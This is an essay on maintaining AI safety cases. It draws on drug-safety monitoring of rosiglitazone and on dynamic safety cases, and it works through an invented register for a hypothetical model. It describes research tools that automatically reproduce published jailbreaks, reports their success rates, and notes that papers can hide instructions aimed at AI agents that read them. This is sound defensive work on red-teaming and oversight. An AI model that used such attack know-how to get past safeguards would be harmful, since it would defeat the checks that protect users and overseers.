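The most instructive failure of monitoring involved rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia to lower blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Individual case reports were unlikely to reveal the drug's heart attack risk. Diabetes itself causes heart disease, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect the drug.

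In May 2007, Nissen and Wolski's *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* combined the results of many trials to compare heart attack risk with and without rosiglitazone. Nissen and Wolski worked at the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital with no special access to GSK's data. They searched published papers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website, and a public registry of GSK's trials for trials that lasted more than 24 weeks and had a randomised control group that didn't take rosiglitazone. touchENDOCRINOLOGY's *The Blow Up* reports that 42 of 116 possible trials qualified.

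They used the Peto method, which compares patients only with others in the same trial:

ln(odds ratio) = Σ(O − E) / ΣV

For each trial, O is the number of heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group, E is the number expected if the drug made no difference, and V is the variance of O. In one large trial, 27 of 1,456 patients on rosiglitazone had heart attacks, as did 41 of 2,895 patients on other drugs. The rosiglitazone group made up about a third of the patients, so E is 22.8 of the 68 heart attacks, and O is 4.2 higher than E.

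Across all the trials, the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 64% higher (odds ratio 1.64), but the confidence interval, 0.98 to 2.74, just included 1, which would mean no effect. The interval for heart attacks implies that the finding was based on only about 13 more heart attacks than expected if the drug had no effect.

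Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that they lacked the original patient data, which they needed to analyse when each event occurred. Their method also gives no weight to trials in which nobody had a heart attack. Later in 2007, George Diamond, Leon Bax and Sanjay Kaul reanalysed the evidence with methods that include those trials, and one method gave a ratio of 1.26, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.72. Whether the result was statistically significant therefore depended on the choice of method, and reasonable statisticians disagreed about which to use.

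GSK had already seen a similar pattern. In August 2006 it gave the FDA its own pooled analysis, which showed a 31% increase in a broader group of heart problems. Most doctors heard about the risk only nine months later, from Nissen and Wolski. In 2012, GSK pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to report some safety data on the drug to the FDA, so a legal duty to monitor and report doesn't guarantee that a company will be candid.

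### What the regulators did

The FDA first said the risk remained unclear and told doctors to keep making individual decisions (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2007), but within weeks its commissioner promised stronger warnings. In July 2007, an advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems, and 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. The FDA added its most prominent type of warning that November. The EMA also concluded in 2007 that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks.

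In September 2010, the two agencies looked at much the same evidence and announced different decisions on the same day. The EMA recommended suspending the drug. The FDA kept it available, but only for patients already taking it successfully and patients whom other drugs didn't help.

GSK's RECORD trial of about 4,400 patients had produced interim results in 2007 that were inconclusive about heart attacks. An FDA reviewer later criticised how the investigators had classified events, so the Duke Clinical Research Institute reviewed the trial's records. In 2013 it reported a heart attack ratio of 1.13, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.59. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions that November and the rest in 2015, but rosiglitazone never returned to the European market.

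The Duke review reassured the FDA, but it didn't refute Nissen and Wolski, because their estimate of 1.43 lies well inside its interval. In 2020, Joshua Wallach and colleagues analysed patient-level data that GSK had since made available and got a ratio of 1.17 for heart attacks (interval 0.92 to 1.51). Thirteen years after the first paper, the best estimate was still a modest increase in risk, and the data were compatible with no increase.

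### The price of acting early or late

Suppose a million patients like those in the trials took rosiglitazone, and 6,000 of them (0.6%) would have had heart attacks without it. If the true ratio was 1.43, the drug would cause about 2,600 more. The increase would be 180 at the lower end of Nissen and Wolski's interval and nearly 5,900 at the upper end. Regulators had to weigh the risk of thousands of heart attacks if they waited for a clear answer against the risk of removing a useful drug over a chance result if they acted at once.

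The harm from acting early depended on what else patients could take. Many could switch to pioglitazone, a similar drug with risks of its own, or to older treatments. That makes the 2010 restrictions easier to defend than if rosiglitazone had been the only treatment, and arguably makes the three-year wait harder to defend. But patients who gave up a drug that suited them were also worse off, and a scare can lead people to stop treatment altogether.

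The FDA's most useful response was probably a numerical rule. From December 2008, it expected makers of new diabetes drugs to show before approval that the upper end of the confidence interval for the cardiovascular risk ratio was below 1.8. If that upper end fell between 1.3 and 1.8, they generally had to run another trial after approval. Because the rule applied to the upper end of the interval, a company with too little data would fail it even if its best estimate showed no harm.

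### Analysis: what AI developers could copy

Applying EMA's guidance to AI developers takes judgement, because it wasn't written for them. The easiest feature to copy is the requirement that each drug company have a Qualified Person responsible for Pharmacovigilance, who, according to EMA, must have full oversight of the approved product information. An AI developer could similarly make one person responsible for outside findings and give that person access to every current safety case. The classifier team would then have someone to tell whenever it fixed a jailbreak.

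AI developers could also search on a fixed weekly schedule and count their deadline from the day of the search, as drug companies do for abstracts. They would need to look beyond journals, because researchers and hobbyists post attacks on preprint sites, code repositories and social media. The drug rules require companies to screen only the websites they control. A similar limit for AI would have excused DeepSeek for overlooking the jailbreak for its previous model that someone had shared on social media.

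For each paper it decides to set aside, a developer would only need to record the date, the model considered and a one-line reason. An auditor could then check a sample of 20 records.

A shared screening service would spare developers from each reading the same papers. Unlike the jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, it would search published work instead of waiting for reports. Like EMA, it should start with what affects many companies, such as general fine-tuning attacks and public scaffolds. Each developer would still have to test the techniques on its own models.

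Other parts of the system depend on a drug keeping the same composition for decades, which lets researchers pool ten years of trials. An AI developer may replace a model within months and retrain its classifiers overnight, so a five-month assessment could easily end after the developer has replaced the product.

Publishing a jailbreak can help people use it, whereas publishing a paper about a drug's side effects doesn't make them more common. EMA can therefore post its screening results every day, but a similar service for AI would have to withhold some techniques until developers had repaired their safeguards.

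Drug regulators can count the patients a drug harms, but AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophic misuse. A year without a large-scale attack is little evidence that the safeguards work. But developers can repeat an experiment on the product itself, and they can often find out within days whether a published attack works on their model. It took years to learn more about rosiglitazone. Restricting a model for a few days is far less disruptive than suspending a drug for years, so developers should be more willing than drug regulators to act on weak evidence.

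The hardest feature to copy is a regulator with its own data. EMA and national authorities validated all 60 of the signals that PRAC took up in 2025, and EMA can search EudraVigilance without a company's permission. EMA reports that in July 2025 the European Commission dropped the requirement for companies to notify the authorities separately of validated signals. The EU's AI Office receives Model Reports, but it has no similar database of attacks and failures, and the developers hold the usage logs. The office would need the scanning team that the Code's drafters proposed, and enough access to models to try new attacks on them, to detect problems independently.

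## Dynamic safety cases: linking new findings to the claims they affect

A developer that screens new papers every week still has to work out which parts of its safety case each one affects. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes this problem in older industries. The requirements, arguments, evidence and design information in a safety case depend on each other, so one change can require many others. Engineers struggle to trace this "ripple effect" through badly organised documents.

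A dynamic safety case makes it routine to trace new findings to the claims they affect. The developer records which evidence supports which claim and attaches a measurable indicator to each assumption. When an indicator shows that an assumption has failed, the developer traces the effect through the argument to its conclusion. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed this for leading AI models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), using methods from self-driving cars. They demonstrated it on a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities, and their system would partly automate revisions to the safety case.

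### Origins in aviation and robotics

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced dynamic safety cases with an example from aviation. They depart from the traditional approach, summarised in the slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), in which engineers write the safety argument at design time to get a system approved. Under that approach, if they have to change the argument once the system is in service, it was invalid to begin with. An AI developer can't work that way, because its assumptions can fail after release.

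Cârlan had worked on the problem before she turned to AI models. In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues (2022) considered vehicles that drive in convoy and robots that work in fleets. These systems can combine their services in too many ways for engineers to check every combination in advance. A general-purpose model poses much the same problem once outsiders put it in their own scaffolds.

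Dynamic safety cases have been developed more in theory than in practice. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, about robots that work alongside people, says that practical applications remain scarce. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that AI agents make such methods more necessary, because systems may change too fast for people to maintain the argument by hand, and AI tools may have selected or summarised the evidence. These are reasons to try dynamic safety cases, but they don't show that the method works.

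### Putting a number on an assumption

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, uses safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as accidents, while leading indicators give earlier warning. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse has to rely mostly on leading indicators, such as the number of hours a tester needs to get past the safeguards.

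Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how a crossed threshold can lower confidence in a claim. They simulated a car that detects traffic cones around road works. A video frame counts as a violation if the car misses at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten frames, they turn the counts into three numbers that add up to 1:

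belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of frames without a violation and s is the number with one. One violation in ten frames gives a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Herd and Heinemann then combine these numbers with their earlier confidence in the claim, using a deliberately lopsided rule in which frames without violations raise confidence gradually and a violation lowers it at once. They also suggest raising the uncertainty over time when no new evidence arrives, which would serve much the same purpose as the six-month testing rule that Anthropic dropped.

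The formula needs care when the claim is about safeguards, because an attacker chooses the jailbreak most likely to work, while a car encounters whatever cones are on the road. Suppose a model resists 10,000 attempts, and then someone publishes a jailbreak that succeeds on its first try. Pooling the results would give a belief of 99.97% that the safeguards hold, even though anyone can now copy the jailbreak. A developer should keep a separate count for each technique and base its confidence on the most successful one.

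### Turning papers into tests

A jailbreak indicator can't reflect a new attack until someone tries it on the model. Several research groups have built software that reads papers and helps test the attacks they describe, so that a developer can rerun each published attack after every change to its safeguards.

In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with four human-written attacks. Their software then searched for recent papers, scored them for novelty and reported success, and added eight more attacks, some of which combined published ideas in new ways. On Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the additions raised the success rate on harmful test requests only modestly, from 75% with the original four attacks to 82% with the full set (the paper reports 86% in one place).

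The software also reworks any attack that succeeds less than 30% of the time in a first trial, and adds it to the collection only once it passes. This helps find strong attacks, but it's a poor rule for maintaining a safety case, because an attack that works 5% of the time is still useful to someone who can keep trying, and it may work better on the next model.

Two systems from 2026 aim to reproduce published attacks faithfully. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write, check and repair code for each attack, which takes 28 minutes on average. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produces a structured description of each attack, which a model then applies to particular requests. Both papers compare the success rates of the reproduced attacks with those in the original papers.

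| | Fang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks converted | 30 | 30 |
| Attacks compared with the original results | 30 | 6 |
| Average gap, in percentage points | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring its direction | 5.7 | 16.7 |
| Range of gaps | −16 to +20 | −34 to +37.5 |

A developer needs to know about each attack individually, so the average gaps are not enough, even though they look excellent. A copy that does 34 points worse than the original could make a serious jailbreak look minor. Fang and colleagues also gave the software a second, more thorough attempt only at attacks that had fallen more than ten points short, and this one-sided procedure improved their average.

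Copies of an attack succeed more often when they are made with the researchers' code. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared copies made from the paper alone with copies made from the paper and its code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the difference was almost 49 percentage points. A developer therefore learns very little if a copy made without the code fails.

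Wu and colleagues used AI models to grade 30 descriptions made by their full method and found severe errors in three. In the comparison with published results, about 10% of the planned tests produced no definite verdict. Their software prepares all its messages in advance, so it can't fully copy attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Fang and colleagues left out attacks that use images or need access to a model's parameters, and papers that used neither of two standard sets of harmful requests.

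Software can also miss attacks in papers it has already processed. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract attacks from 932 papers published since the start of 2023. In a spot check, the model found 76 of 85 attacks, and those it missed were mostly lesser-known. One well-known attack appeared under 29 different names. Only about 18% of recently reported attacks were new in kind, so a developer can often match a paper to a test it already has. But it shouldn't rely on the standard test collections alone, because the three main ones covered at most six of the 24 combinations of target and technique that Iyer and colleagues defined.

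The software could be attacked, because a paper or code repository can contain hidden instructions for the AI agents that read it. Fang and colleagues recommend treating papers and repositories as untrusted. A developer should run the conversion on machines that have no access to its models' parameters or its safety records.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Even a fast test takes time, so the developer has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new paper has a 20% chance of describing a jailbreak that works on the developer's model. If it works, leaving the affected features available causes $4 million of expected harm a day. Restricting them prevents that harm but costs $300,000 a day in lost business. A reliable test takes two days, and a repair would be ready after ten.

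| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model open for ten days | 0.2 × 10 × $4m | $8.0 million |
| Restrict for ten days without testing | 10 × $0.3m | $3.0 million |
| Test first, then restrict if the jailbreak works | 0.2 × (2 × $4m + 8 × $0.3m) | $2.1 million |
| Restrict during the test, then continue only if it works | 2 × $0.3m + 0.2 × 8 × $0.3m | $1.1 million |

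Restricting during the test is better than testing first if the jailbreak has more than a 7.5% chance of working ($0.3 million divided by $4 million). A temporary restriction therefore needs much weaker evidence than a permanent one.

The table assumes a perfect test. If the test misses one in five working jailbreaks, the cost of the best policy rises from $1.1 million to about $2.3 million, because the developer reopens a model that is still vulnerable. A second team that works in parallel and catches half of those misses would save about $600,000, so replication is worth paying for even when the first result is negative.

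Before testing a jailbreak, a developer has to estimate the chance that it works, and past results offer a rough guide. Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, five (one in six) succeeded at least 20% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They tested that model without a company's classifiers around it, so a typical attack is probably less likely to work on a well-defended hosted model.

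The developer can't apply the one-in-six figure to every paper anyway. The collection that Iyer and colleagues studied grew by about five papers a week, so a developer that restricted its model for two days after each one would never lift the restriction, and customers and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Automatic conversion takes half an hour per attack, so the developer can try most attacks on the day they appear and restrict the model only when an attack looks promising or the software can't copy it reliably.

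Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for some minimum period, to avoid overreacting to noise. That suits a camera that occasionally performs badly for a second. After a public jailbreak, however, waiting delays the least disruptive and most reversible step, so the developer should apply the rule to permanent changes and to lifting restrictions.

### Illustration: a register for model M

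An assumption register puts these pieces in one place. The example below is for M, the hypothetical hosted model from the first section, and all its entries are invented.

| Assumption | Sources watched | Indicator | Trigger | Responsible person | Deadline for a test | Interim measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M can't carry out a break-in alone | Papers on agents, code sites, leaderboards | Best score anyone has gotten from M on the 40 exercises (now 9) | 17 | Head of capability testing | 5 days | Limit computation per task |
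| The exercises resemble real break-ins | Studies of test quality, incident reports | Real networks broken into by models that score below 20 | 1 | Head of test design | 10 days | Lower M's limit from 20 to 15 |
| Beginners need a long time to get past the safeguards | Jailbreak papers, bounty reports, forums | Hours needed by a tester with a beginner's skills and anything public (now 80) | Below 40 | Head of safeguards | 2 days | Cyber help for verified customers only |
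| Screened fine-tuning data leave M's refusals intact | Papers on fine-tuning attacks | Share of harmful requests that a fine-tuned copy answers (now 1%) | 5% | Head of fine-tuning | 3 days | Pause new fine-tuning |
| Findings that are tolerable separately are tolerable together | The register's own log | Exercises M completes behind its safeguards with the best public scaffold and jailbreak (now 2) | 10 | Owner of the safety case | 5 days | The strictest measure among the rows involved |

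*Defeater Cards* offers 16 criteria for keeping such records, derived from 46 papers. The register should also note the version of M, who raised each doubt and what expertise they had, the risk remaining after a repair, and any overruled objections.

Suppose that on a Monday the daily search finds a paper, published without code, about a jailbreak that worked on 70% of harmful requests to two rival models. A screener links the paper to the assumption about beginners, and the conversion software builds a copy of the jailbreak within an hour. M refuses all 20 test requests.

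The head of safeguards keeps the entry open. She would give a typical jailbreak paper a 5% chance of working on M, but both rivals use classifiers much like M's, so she starts at 20% for this one. She assumes that the software misses half of all working jailbreaks when it has no code. After the failed test, the chance that the jailbreak works on M is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. That is still above the 7.5% break-even point, so she limits cyber help to verified customers and asks the researchers for their code.

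The code arrives on Tuesday, and with it M answers six of the 20 requests. A tester with a beginner's skills takes six hours to get M's help with one stage of a break-in, well below the 40-hour trigger.

On Wednesday, the owner of the safety case checks which higher-level claims are affected. The claim that safeguards block help with single stages has failed. The conclusion that M adds little risk depends on that claim, and the uplift model puts expected harm over the developer's threshold within three weeks if M is open to everyone. The claim that M can't carry out a break-in alone still holds, because M's best score remains 9. She also has testers combine the jailbreak with the best public scaffold, and M completes six exercises, below the trigger of ten. So the developer keeps M available but leaves the restriction in place.

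The following Monday, a retrained classifier blocks all 20 requests. Four testers then spend 50 hours each on variants over the next week and a half, and none gets through. The developer lifts the restriction and replaces the 80 hours in the register with "more than 50". If a tester had succeeded within 40 hours, the restriction would have stayed. If the combined test had reached 20 exercises and the restriction hadn't kept beginners out, the developer would have had to withdraw M.

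### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could fall into what engineers in older industries call "paper safety", where safety cases merely approve what a company has already decided to do. They also criticize the focus on deployment, comparing AI to aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, with test flights forming only part of the argument for their safety.

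This criticism applies to M's register because the register starts at release. But it isn't a criticism of updating safety cases. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both the 2015 paper on dynamic safety cases and this critique, which calls safety cases "dynamic documents". The remedy is to open the register before training, when a new finding can still change the data or the design.

Another worry is that people defend arguments they wrote themselves. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

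Their reply doesn't fully answer him, because a developer can collect plenty of evidence and still choose convenient indicators. In the example, the head of safeguards is responsible for the assumption that her own safeguards work. She could set the trigger at 40 hours because she expects never to see it. Someone outside her team should set the triggers, and somebody should have the job of arguing that the safety case fails, as Barrett's reviewers did for DeepMind's. Older industries also name a risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk, which makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else has checked.

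A harder problem is that indicators, like the EU Code's lists of conditions, cover only what somebody thought to write down. *Defeater Cards* makes the same point about continuous assurance in general, which needs triggers set in advance and doesn't handle changes of context.

Herd and Heinemann describe two partial answers from safety engineering. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy identify how each claim could turn out false and use that to decide what to monitor. Ratiu and colleagues add indicators that test whether the other indicators are adequate. For M, one such indicator could be the share of serious findings that fit no row in the register. If three out of ten don't fit, the register needs new rows. Measuring that share still depends on somebody recognising that a finding is serious.

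The argument itself may also be flawed. AISI has written that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases aren't possible yet. If M's safety case overlooks some route to harm, all five indicators can look fine while the risk grows, and the good readings might make people overconfident. The developer can still use the register to learn when one of its stated reasons for releasing M has stopped being true, which is useful as long as nobody treats the register as proof that M is safe.

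Updating only the parts of a case that a finding affects also reduces paperwork, which can take time away from thinking. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method called ReASSURE, which identifies those parts and ranks the evidence to renew using costs assigned in advance. In the example, the developer retested only two of M's five assumptions. Routine screening of five papers a week, at half an hour each, would take one person about two and a half hours. Most of the remaining effort would go into testing attacks, which the developer should be doing anyway.
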